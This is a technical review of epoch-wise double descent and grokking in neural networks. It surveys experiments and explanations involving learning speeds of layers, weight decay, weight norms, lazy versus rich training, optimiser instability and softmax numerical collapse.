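Weight decay can also prevent the second descent. In the formulas, the strength of weight decay, λ, adds to 1/(ηt), which shrinks as training goes on. Once 1/(ηt) is much smaller than λ, further training makes little difference. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, for example, training indefinitely has roughly the same effect as training for 1,000 steps without weight decay. Pezeshki and colleagues compared this prediction with a ResNet18 that they trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise for 1,000 epochs. With little weight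 decay, test error had two descents. With a moderate amount, the curve was U-shaped, because weight decay stopped the network from learning the slow features but not from overfitting the fast ones. The linear model matches the shape of these curves but does not predict the epochs or error rates of a real network.

### Changing the speed of individual layers

The fast and slow features are harder to identify in a deep network. Heckel and Yilmaz looked for differences in learning speed between layers. For a five-layer convolutional network, they calculated, before training, how strongly the outputs respond to changes in each layer's weights. The directions in which training moves fastest belonged mostly to the final layer, the readout, so it should learn much faster than the layers that compute the representation.

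When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and the same learning rate in all layers, test error had a bump. Using a smaller learning rate in the readout removed the bump and reduced the lowest test error reached during the run. In a ResNet18, reducing the learning rate in the later half of the layers had a similar effect on the bump.

The learning-speed account predicts this result. The complexity account doesn't obviously explain why the bump disappeared, since the network, data and noise were the same in both runs. However, a slower readout also delays the point at which the network can fit the wrong labels, so the complexity account might still explain the result if the change altered the approach to the threshold.

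An experiment by Stephenson and Lee closes most of this gap because it changes the readout in the opposite direction. They trained a ResNet18 in the usual way, but at each epoch they tested it with a readout computed by formula to be approximately what it would be at the end of its training, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The bump in test error disappeared at every level of label noise they tried, up to 40%. When there was label noise, test error was also lower than with the ordinary readout.

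Stephenson and Lee call this a counterexample to the effective complexity hypothesis, because their procedure's effective complexity passes the number of training examples without a peak in test error. The hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall near that threshold, so a smooth decline does not contradict it. But for the same reason, the hypothesis cannot explain why one readout produces a peak and the other does not. It also cannot explain why test error has no peak with clean labels, where effective complexity also passes the number of examples.

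They also removed fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 directions in which the images vary most. These account for 90% of the variance and show mostly large shapes. The bump vanished, although the network could still fit the training set. But test error was worse, which suggests that the missing detail contained useful features that the network normally learns late.

In model-wise double descent, variance rises to a peak at the threshold and then falls. But in Heckel and Yilmaz's five-layer network, variance kept rising as training went on, so the second descent must have come from falling bias. This is a further reason to doubt that longer training and larger size produce the peak in the same way.

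The learning-speed account is the better supported of the two, at least for whether a bump appears at all, but its exact results do not cover deep networks. For two-layer networks, Heckel and Yilmaz prove only an upper bound on the error, and only if the network is extremely wide. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) identifies another possible cause, which is absent from single-layer models. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) trace one example to a non-standard training recipe that damaged the representation and misaligned the readout.

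### Particle-physics data

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately added wrong labels to photographs. Vigl and Heinrich (2025), in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, looked for the effect in simulated data from the ATLAS experiment at CERN. In one task, networks estimated the momentum of a jet, a narrow spray of particles, from the tracks it contained. The networks trained on 40,000 jets for up to 4,000 epochs. Test loss fell, rose and fell again both as the networks grew and as training continued, but the second descent did not reach as low as the first in either case.

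In another task, a three-layer network sorted collision events into four classes, one for a hypothetical new particle process and three for known ones. Vigl and Heinrich trained it once on 800,000 events with equal numbers in each class, and once on 7 million events in the unequal proportions the simulation produced. Test loss fell a second time with the unbalanced set but not with the balanced one. Vigl and Heinrich suggest that class imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features.

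That would fit the learning-speed account, but the unbalanced set was also almost nine times as large, so the cause could be the imbalance, the size or both. To separate them, someone would have to train the same network on an unbalanced set of 800,000 events or a balanced set of 7 million.

The results for early stopping also varied between datasets. When Vigl and Heinrich took the best epoch of each run in a 15-class version of the task, the model-wise peak disappeared for networks trained on 3,000 events. It remained for those trained on 150,000, although these networks also had 16 layers instead of three.

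### What happens to wrong labels inside the network

Learning speeds can explain why test error falls again, but not how a network can do well on new images while reproducing thousands of wrong training labels. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) examined this in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* by training fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. They trained the largest network for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million, and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled training images separately.

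For about the first 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only the correct labels. Between epochs 100 and 7,000 it also learned the wrong ones, and its test loss rose. From about epoch 7,000, when it already fitted the wrong labels well, its test loss fell again. The five-layer network's test loss showed neither a rise nor a second descent, while the three-layer network's test loss rose and did not fall again. Kubo and colleagues regard this as consistent with the results for three sizes of ResNet18 in the earlier experiments, but the match is only approximate, because in those experiments the medium-sized networks overfitted and the small ones kept improving.

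By the end of training, all three networks fitted both the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, so a close fit to noisy data was not enough to cause a second descent.

Kubo and colleagues examined how the networks separated correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones. They took all images of one true class, such as frogs, and compared each layer's average responses to the two groups. The responses were similar at first, but in the five- and seven-layer networks they began to diverge at around epoch 1,000, when the networks were quickly learning the wrong labels. They diverged most in the layers near the output. Test images that these networks classified correctly produced responses like those to correctly labelled training images, while misclassified test images produced responses more like those to mislabelled training images.

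This separation may be necessary for the second descent, but it can't be sufficient, because the five-layer network separated the images about as well as the seven-layer one and had no second descent. The seven-layer network also developed a single neuron in its second hidden layer that responded more than ten times as strongly as a typical neuron there. This response began to grow at about the epoch where test loss started to fall. Kubo and colleagues propose that such a neuron helps to compress the general pattern of the images into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to memorise wrong labels. Their evidence is mainly the timing, and the two smaller networks developed similar neurons just before the millionth epoch but had no second descent. Removing the neuron and measuring the test error would be a more direct test.

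Kubo and colleagues describe the final state of the seven-layer network as benign overfitting. The fall in test loss from its peak shows that some of the damage was reversed, but overfitting is benign only if little damage remains. One way to check would be to train the same network on the correct labels and compare the test errors.

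## How is delayed generalisation after memorisation documented?

In grokking, test accuracy jumps long after an epoch-wise double-descent peak would appear. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), researchers at OpenAI found the effect when they accidentally trained a small network for far longer than usual. They named it after "grok", a word the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined for complete understanding.

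### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables, including one for division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The table has 9,312 entries, because x can take 97 values and y can take 96, as y cannot be 0.

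Each entry became an equation such as 1 / 2 = 49, and the network had to predict the answer. It received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 49 comes after 48. A random half of the equations formed the training set and the other half the test set. Random guessing would get about 1% of the answers right.

The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000, and it approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. At the usual batch size of 512, a million steps is roughly 100,000 epochs. Early stopping with a patience of 20 epochs, or about 200 steps, would almost certainly have ended this run long before test accuracy rose. Test loss gave no earlier sign of improvement, because it rose from about step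 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall.

Power and colleagues chose this run's settings to show how late generalisation can begin. They trained without weight decay for up to a million steps, whereas most of their other runs used strong weight decay and stopped at 100,000. The run shows that grokking can occur without weight decay, but its delay is an extreme case.

### Smaller training sets and longer delays

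Test accuracy lagged far behind training accuracy only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise within the step limit. With more data, the two curves rose almost together.

Power and colleagues measured how the delay depends on training set size, using a table that combines pairs of permutations (reorderings) of five objects. There are 120 permutations, so the table has 14,400 entries. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the entries, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. If this means 1% of the whole table, going from 30% to 25% makes that time between five and eight times as long. The time to 99% training accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the training set shrank, so the gap between memorisation and generalisation grew mainly because generalisation came later.

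Final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training-set sizes, and only the time needed to reach it changed. In most learning problems, less data leads to worse final performance.

The networks also learned several other operations. Operations in which the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar ones in which it does, such as subtraction. But for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalised within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues concluded that these networks had only memorised their examples. It is unclear whether a longer run would have helped, since the division run would also have looked like a failure if it had ended at step 100,000.

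### Weight decay, noise and wrong labels

In Power and colleagues' experiments on the permutation table, weight decay more than halved the training data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of zero helped less. Adding noise to the updates also helped. The learning rate had to stay within a range of about a factor of ten. Every variant reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so training accuracy did not show which settings would work best.

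Power and colleagues also added label noise by replacing the answers to some training equations with answers to others. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy in about the same time. Up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on how much data the networks needed to generalise, but 2,000 or 3,000 made generalisation much harder. A network can therefore memorise many wrong answers and still learn the rule, which is a form of benign overfitting.

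### How researchers measure the delay

There is no strict definition of grokking. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that researchers consider a curve more typical of grokking when the gap between memorisation and generalisation is longer, training accuracy is nearly perfect and test accuracy jumps more abruptly.

Most measurements of the delay use accuracy thresholds. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures it from the first step with 99% training accuracy to the first with 99% test accuracy. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) uses about 95% for both, and *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) uses zero error. Moving the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

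A single crossing of the accuracy threshold can mislead when accuracy fluctuates. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) therefore requires test accuracy of at least 98% at three consecutive checks. At high learning rates, accuracy in Xu's runs swung above and below the threshold without settling.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, set the thresholds at 99% for training accuracy and 98% for test accuracy, because some networks spent many epochs just above 98% test accuracy and they did not want to count that as grokking. They do count any other delay, even a single epoch, which has little in common with the 100,000 epochs of the original experiment. For one network size, the shortest delay in ten runs was one epoch on one type of graphics processor and zero on another.

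The measured delay also depends on how researchers score training accuracy. Song and Ye scored it during each epoch, while dropout was randomly switching off parts of the network, but measured test accuracy after the epoch with the whole network active. In a separate experiment with random labels, scoring the training examples with the whole network made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster. Song and Ye may therefore have dated memorisation too late and understated the delay, but they still found one in 13,407 of 17,360 modular-division runs. The smallest networks that learned the task tended to generalise without a delay.

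### How sudden the jump is

The best-known plot of grokking makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because its time axis is logarithmic, which gives each tenfold increase in steps the same width. If the axis runs from 1 to 1,000,000, the plateau from step 1,000 to step 100,000 takes up a third of the width and the rise in test accuracy takes up a sixth. On a linear axis, the plateau would take up about 10% and the rise about 90%, because the rise lasted for far more steps.

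In other runs, test accuracy does rise quickly, so it helps to measure how long the rise takes separately from the delay. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) marks the interval in which test accuracy goes from 10% to 90%, counting only crossings that last. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits S-shaped curves to training and test accuracy and compares their positions and steepness.

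### A study of depth, architecture, activation and regularisation

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, repeated the experiment with addition modulo 97, training on only 20% of the 9,409 pairs. In their baseline run, a two-layer fully connected network reached 100% training accuracy at step 1,000 and 99% test accuracy at step 33,000.

Test accuracy on the plateau is described as near chance, but it was about 20%, and guessing would give 1%. The network's design probably explains the difference. It adds the learned codes for the two numbers, so a + b and b + a become the same input. With a fifth of all pairs in the training set, about a fifth of the test pairs are mirror images of memorised ones, and a network can get those right without learning anything about addition.

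The delay varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Four of five runs of the two-layer network grokked after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the other had not grokked when training ended at step 400,000.

Weight decay had the clearest effect. The table gives the results for a four-layer network, with three runs at each setting.

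| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | None within 400,000 steps |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Did not memorise |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | Did not memorise |

As weight decay grows from 0.0001 to 0.001, the delay shrinks almost in proportion. If the same pattern holds at 0.00001, the delay would be about two million steps, five times the length of the run. The failures at the top of the table may therefore be runs that ended before the networks could generalise. At the bottom, weight decay was so strong that the networks never fit the training set.

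This second kind of failure also explains a surprising claim about depth. Manir and Rupa report that four-layer networks consistently failed to grok, while eight-layer networks grokked in three of five runs. But those four-layer networks never reached 99% training accuracy. Wider four-layer networks with less weight decay and a higher learning rate grokked in all five runs, after a mean delay of 45,600 steps. The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because the eight-layer networks were also wider and had extra components that stabilise training.

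The architecture comparison is similarly uncertain. Transformers had a mean delay of 50,800 steps, only slightly longer than the 45,600 of the fully connected networks. When Manir and Rupa tuned weight decay separately for each architecture, the mean delay fell to 26,800 steps for the fully connected networks but stayed at 50,800 for the transformers, even though the transformers' tuned setting had looked twice as good in three preliminary runs. The delays vary too much for three or five runs to establish a twofold difference.

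The activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input, made a larger difference, but its effect depended on the other settings. The wider four-layer networks grokked about four times sooner with GELU, a smooth function, than with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In the narrower networks with more weight decay, none of the five GELU runs grokked, while two of the five ReLU runs did.

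### Beyond arithmetic

Xu looked for grokking in two tasks with language-like structure. One was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. After training on 2,048 commands, 12 of 13 runs met Xu's criterion, at steps ranging from about 1,700 to 115,000 depending mainly on the learning rate. The other task was to state how many brackets were still open at each position in a string of 24 brackets. Xu used only 50 training strings for this task, though each string supplies 24 labels. All runs used strong weight decay. The criterion marks when test accuracy rises but sets no minimum delay after memorisation, so the number of runs that met it does not show how long the plateaus lasted.

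Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, studied fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST digits. Following earlier work, they induced grokking by making the initial weights eight times larger than usual. With 5,000 training images, deeper networks took longer both to fit the training set and to generalise.

With 7,000 images, the test accuracy of the 8- and 12-layer networks rose together with training accuracy, levelled off at a moderate value, then surged again after training accuracy had reached its maximum. The 4-layer network had no second surge. Because the networks had enlarged weights, it is hard to tell how often this late improvement would happen in ordinary training.

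The effect of weight decay depended on the amount of data. With 2,000 images, the network did not generalise at 0.005, the weakest setting Fan and colleagues tried. With 5,000 images, it generalised without a delay at 0.005 but grokked at 0.01. Stronger weight decay therefore does not always shorten the delay, although it did over most of the range Manir and Rupa tested.

### Delayed robustness to adversarial inputs

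Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, report a late improvement in accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to make a network answer wrongly. The networks had standard initial weights and were trained on ordinary image tasks. Throughout training, they generated new adversarial versions of the test images to suit the current network.

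In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on these altered images began to rise after about 10,000 steps, long after the network had learned to classify ordinary test images. By step 200,000 it almost matched ordinary test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues found similar delays on CIFAR-100, on Imagenette (a set of larger photographs), on MNIST with only 1,000 training images, and in a language model trained on Shakespeare.

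Although these experiments used standard datasets, their networks lacked batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers that rescales values inside a network during training. When Humayun and colleagues added it to the CIFAR-10 networks, the late improvement disappeared or came much later.

Delayed robustness differs from grokking in the original sense, which is delayed improvement on new examples from the same source as the training set. These networks already did well on such examples. Their training and test curves would have looked normal to anyone who did not also test them on adversarial images. The experiments show that useful changes can continue after both curves have flattened, but they give no reason to expect that a network with poor test accuracy will recover.

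### What the documented cases share

Most of the clearest cases of grokking involve small, clean datasets in which an exact rule determines every answer. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) lists earlier studies, mainly of arithmetic and other rule-based tasks, with a few exceptions such as handwritten digits and film reviews. Fan and colleagues had to enlarge the initial weights to produce grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Google PAIR notes that even on suitable tasks, grokking disappears if the model size, weight decay or amount of data is wrong.

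Evidence is scarcest for natural data and ordinary training settings. None of these experiments estimates how often a network that has memorised a few hundred photographs or patient records will later grok. Song and Ye's thousands of runs come closest to a base rate, but they all used a task on which grokking was already well known. Many other comparisons use three to five runs. A run that ends without grokking gives only a lower limit on the delay.

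These researchers also had large test sets, because they could generate as many examples as they liked or hold back most of a large dataset. Xu used 5,000 other bracket strings to test the networks trained on 50. Someone who had only those 50 strings and trained on all of them would have seen training accuracy level off near 100%, with no test curve to show the later rise in test accuracy.

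## What delays generalisation in a neural network that groks?

On the plateau before grokking, a network already answers nearly all its training examples correctly, so something other than correcting mistakes must move it towards a general rule. The main explanations involve weight decay, features that change slowly, or the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. The clearest evidence of what happens on the plateau comes from a network small enough for researchers to work out how it computes its answers.

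### How the rule forms before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

The trained network turned out to add numbers by rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. Standard trigonometric identities turn the sines and cosines for a and b into those for a + b. The network then gives each possible answer c a score, which is a weighted version of

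score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. This network used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues then went back through the training run with two new measures. One was the loss with only the five key frequencies kept. The other was the training loss with only those frequencies removed, which rises when the network relies on the rule for its training answers. They divided the run into three phases:

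- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network fitted the training examples without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** A circuit is a part of the network's computation that does a particular job. The training loss without the key frequencies rose, so the network was gradually switching to the rule, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
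- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly fell.

The jump in test accuracy therefore came after most of the rule had formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the lag to noise from the memorising part of the network, which outweighs the rule's output on new examples until cleanup removes it.

These measures would not have helped anyone watching the plateau, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network. They also could not predict when the jump would come. The measures are specific to one task, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even for that task, different training settings can produce different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces how such frequencies emerge from random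 starting weights in two-layer networks. The three phases alone don't explain why a network that already fits its training data would replace one solution with another.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose a reason for the replacement. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Larger logits reduce the cross-entropy loss even when the answers are already right, while weight decay penalises the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits with the same weight norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, gradient descent can still lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

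On this account, grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but develops more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked the logic in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one memorising and one generalising, where training could change only the strength of each. Test loss fell after a delay when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to develop. It never fell when the generalising table was less efficient than the memorising one. When both tables developed at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss.

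Varma and colleagues built these ingredients into the simulation, so it shows only that the ingredients can produce the curves. Their stronger evidence comes from real networks, where they varied the size of the training set.

### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each additional example, while a rule that already gives the right answer needs no change. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising adds 0.02 units of squared norm per example and the rule has a squared norm of 30 units in total. The two are then equally efficient at 1,500 examples. This crossover is the critical dataset size. With fewer examples, weight decay favours memorisation, and further training doesn't help the network generalise.

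To test the premise, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on large training sets, where nearly all of the output came from the trigonometric rule. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce a given logit, while the others did not.

They also predicted an effect they call ungrokking, which they believed nobody had reported. They trained a network on the whole addition table until it had learned the rule perfectly, then continued training on only part of the table. If that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the rule still fitted every remaining example. As they had predicted, the drop occurred at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, because any weight decay favours the more efficient circuit.

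Near the critical size, both circuits may contribute to the network's output. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or about 12 to 16% of the table. At least six showed semi-grokking, their term for a late rise to partial accuracy, which was 83% in one case. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partial cases would also have improved with more training, so it is hard to know which had finished improving.

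Power and colleagues needed less than half as much data when they used weight decay, which seems to conflict with the finding about its effect. But they counted a network as successful only if it generalised within a fixed number of steps, so weight decay may have made networks generalise sooner without changing the critical dataset size.

This account does not explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks. It also depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' longest run grokked without any. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself be biased towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay is.

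### Large starting weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the weight norm itself. A network with large weights can fit a small training set in many ways, most of which generalise poorly. Solutions that generalise well lie near some smaller norm, w_c. If training starts at a norm w₀ far above w_c, the network quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set. The training gradient is then almost zero, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights. If the norm falls exponentially at a rate γ, it reaches w_c after a time

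t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving weight decay should therefore double the delay before the network generalises. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small network on 100 examples to reproduce the outputs of another network of the same shape, starting with weights twice the usual size. The time to 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, while the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. With no weight decay, the network did not generalise during the run. When the starting weights were half the usual size, it generalised quickly at every weight decay setting.

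They then enlarged the starting weights of a network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits. Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set, and the delay grew rapidly as they reduced the number of images towards a minimum. In a similar experiment with 1,000 film reviews, the network fitted its training set within about 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000. The inverse relation to weight decay comes from the imitation task, not from these experiments on real data.

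Networks grok on arithmetic even without artificially enlarged weights. Liu and colleagues argue that the weights grow large during training on such tasks, while the network memorises answers with a poor representation of the numbers. A good representation needs a much smaller weight norm. When they kept the norm small on an arithmetic task, the delay almost disappeared.

One of their experiments doesn't fit the simplest form of this explanation. A network trained to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples, with starting weights three times the usual size, improved sharply around step 10,000 without any weight decay. They infer that something else in the training procedure acts like weight decay.

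### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, develop the norm account into a formula. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ when the training gradient is negligible. The squared norm V then shrinks by a share of about 2ηλ per step. If V is V_mem when the network has memorised its examples and V_post when it generalises, the delay is roughly

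delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ)

Truong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the delay matches this formula up to a constant factor. The table applies the formula to their measurements of transformers trained on modular addition, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The norms and measured delays are averages over seven runs.

| Modulus | V_mem | V_post | Delay from formula | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
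| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,320 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,010 | 585 |

The formula predicts the correct order of the three delays but underestimates the differences between them. The correlation between predicted and measured delays was 0.91 across all seven moduli in the experiment.

Stronger weight decay led to earlier grokking between 0.1 and 1, much as expected. Every network in this range grokked, on average at step 12,700 with weight decay of 0.1 and step 2,100 with weight decay of 1. No network grokked with weight decay of 0.01 or less. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a gap between the two norms, but those runs ended after 15,000 steps. At 0.01, even a modest gap would delay grokking by around 100,000 steps, so the runs were too short to show whether the networks would have grokked.

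The formula can also forecast the delay. Once a network has memorised its training set, the method fits a curve to the next 50 to 100 values of the squared norm to estimate how fast the norm is falling and where it will settle. Over 60 runs, the forecasts were wrong by 35% on average, and 57 of them were too long. This is accurate enough to decide how long to train. But all 60 runs used the same arithmetic task and settings, under which networks reliably grok, so the forecast doesn't show whether a network on a different task will grok at all.

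### Holding the weight norm fixed

Truong and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a delay requires the weight norm to be higher at memorisation than at generalisation. A later experiment by some of the same researchers limits how far this result applies. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 59. These networks normally grokked when the weight norm had fallen to about 55. The researchers then repeated the training, rescaling all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

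Networks grokked at every norm tested. The median time was 1,492 steps with the norm at 85% of its usual grokking value, 4,077 at 100%, 13,426 at 115% and about 28,000 at 130%. The norm therefore strongly affects timing, but grokking doesn't require one particular norm, and it can happen while the norm stays constant. At 130%, no network had grokked by step 20,000, but most did within the next 10,000 steps. The group had earlier concluded from 20,000-step runs that a high norm prevents grokking.

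Changing the weight norm once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual path as training continued. The norm also had much less influence in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. In such a network, most weights can grow or shrink with little effect on the outputs, so the total weight norm is a poor guide to progress.

### Features that change late

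Some networks grok while their weight norm is rising. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found this in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. They attribute the delay to features that hardly change at first.

While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the network's output for an input x is approximately

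f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f(w₀, x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. These derivatives act as a fixed set of features, and training only learns how to combine them. This is called lazy training. If the initial features suit the task badly, the network may still be able to fit its training examples with them, but it will do poorly on new ones. Test performance improves later, when the features themselves begin to change, which is called rich training.

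The delay also depends on the amount of data. In Kumar and colleagues' main example, the correct output is the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. A model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while a network that adapts its features needs on the order of D. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that means 10,000 examples for the fixed-feature model and 100 for the network. A delay is possible between these two amounts, because the network can't generalise with much less data and its initial features are good enough with much more.

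To test this explanation separately from the weight norm, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant without changing the size of the starting weights. With a larger constant, the network can fit the training data with smaller changes to its weights, so its features change less. The delay grew longer with a large constant and disappeared with a small one. A small constant also removed the delay in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and in the MNIST network with enlarged weights. The size of the starting weights therefore can't be the whole explanation. Enlarged weights may cause a delay mainly because they also make training lazy.

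Another test kept the inputs fixed but used labels constructed to suit the network's initial features to different degrees. The network generalised immediately when the labels suited those features well, and after a delay when the match was weaker. It did not generalise with the least suitable labels.

Kumar and colleagues do not derive how much data or time a network needs to leave the plateau, and they say the role of adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, remains poorly understood. A model can also generalise late without its features changing. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points to linear models that do so, and Kim (2026) solves one of them exactly in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*.

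### Delays in loss and in accuracy

Kumar and colleagues look for grokking in the loss rather than in accuracy. Gradient descent minimises the loss, and in tasks with numerical answers, accuracy depends on how close an answer must be to count as correct. Liu and colleagues counted an answer in the imitation task as correct if its error was below 0.01. If the error on every test example shrinks steadily from 0.05 to 0.005, accuracy goes from 0 to 100% as the errors pass 0.01, without any sudden change in the network.

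A late jump in accuracy may therefore reflect the choice of threshold. The threshold can't explain the arithmetic results, where the test loss also stayed high for a long time before it fell. But its possible effect is a reason to plot both loss and accuracy before treating a jump in accuracy as a change in what the network has learned.

### Instability in the optimiser

*The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a different trigger for grokking. Very late in training, adaptive optimisers can alternate between stable and unstable periods, while the norm of the last layer's weights rises and falls in cycles called slingshots. In the paper's experiments without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost only at the start of slingshots and was absent without them.

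Slingshots can't be a general cause of grokking. Kumar and colleagues saw grokking with plain gradient descent, which is not an adaptive optimiser, and most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without slingshots. Slingshots may still help some networks without weight decay leave a plateau.

### When rounding errors stop learning

Kumar and colleagues' network grokked without regularisation, but Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of it. The loss function may explain the difference, since Kumar's group used squared error and Nanda's used cross-entropy. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) show in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that cross-entropy can stop learning because computers store numbers with limited precision.

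The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. For the correct class y it computes

p = exp(z_y)/Σ exp(z_k)

where the z_k are the logits of all the classes. After memorisation, the logits keep growing as the network becomes more confident. Eventually, exp(z_y) is so much larger than the other terms that adding them no longer changes the stored sum. In standard 32-bit arithmetic with two classes, this happens when the correct logit leads by about 16. The computer then records p as exactly 1 and the loss as exactly 0, and the gradient that would strengthen the correct answer vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes it from a related failure, underflow, in which a number becomes too small to store.

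Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without regularisation and counted how many training examples had collapsed at each epoch. With enough data, the networks began to generalise but stopped improving when collapse set in. Collapse came later with 64-bit arithmetic, where the correct class's lead has to reach about 36. With less data, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all, and the curves looked like lasting overfitting. Generalisation stopped in much the same way when they deliberately set the gradient for the correct class to zero.

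"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks that had been stuck at chance on the test set grokked without weight decay, while their weight norms rose substantially. This is strong evidence that rounding errors had been preventing them from generalising.

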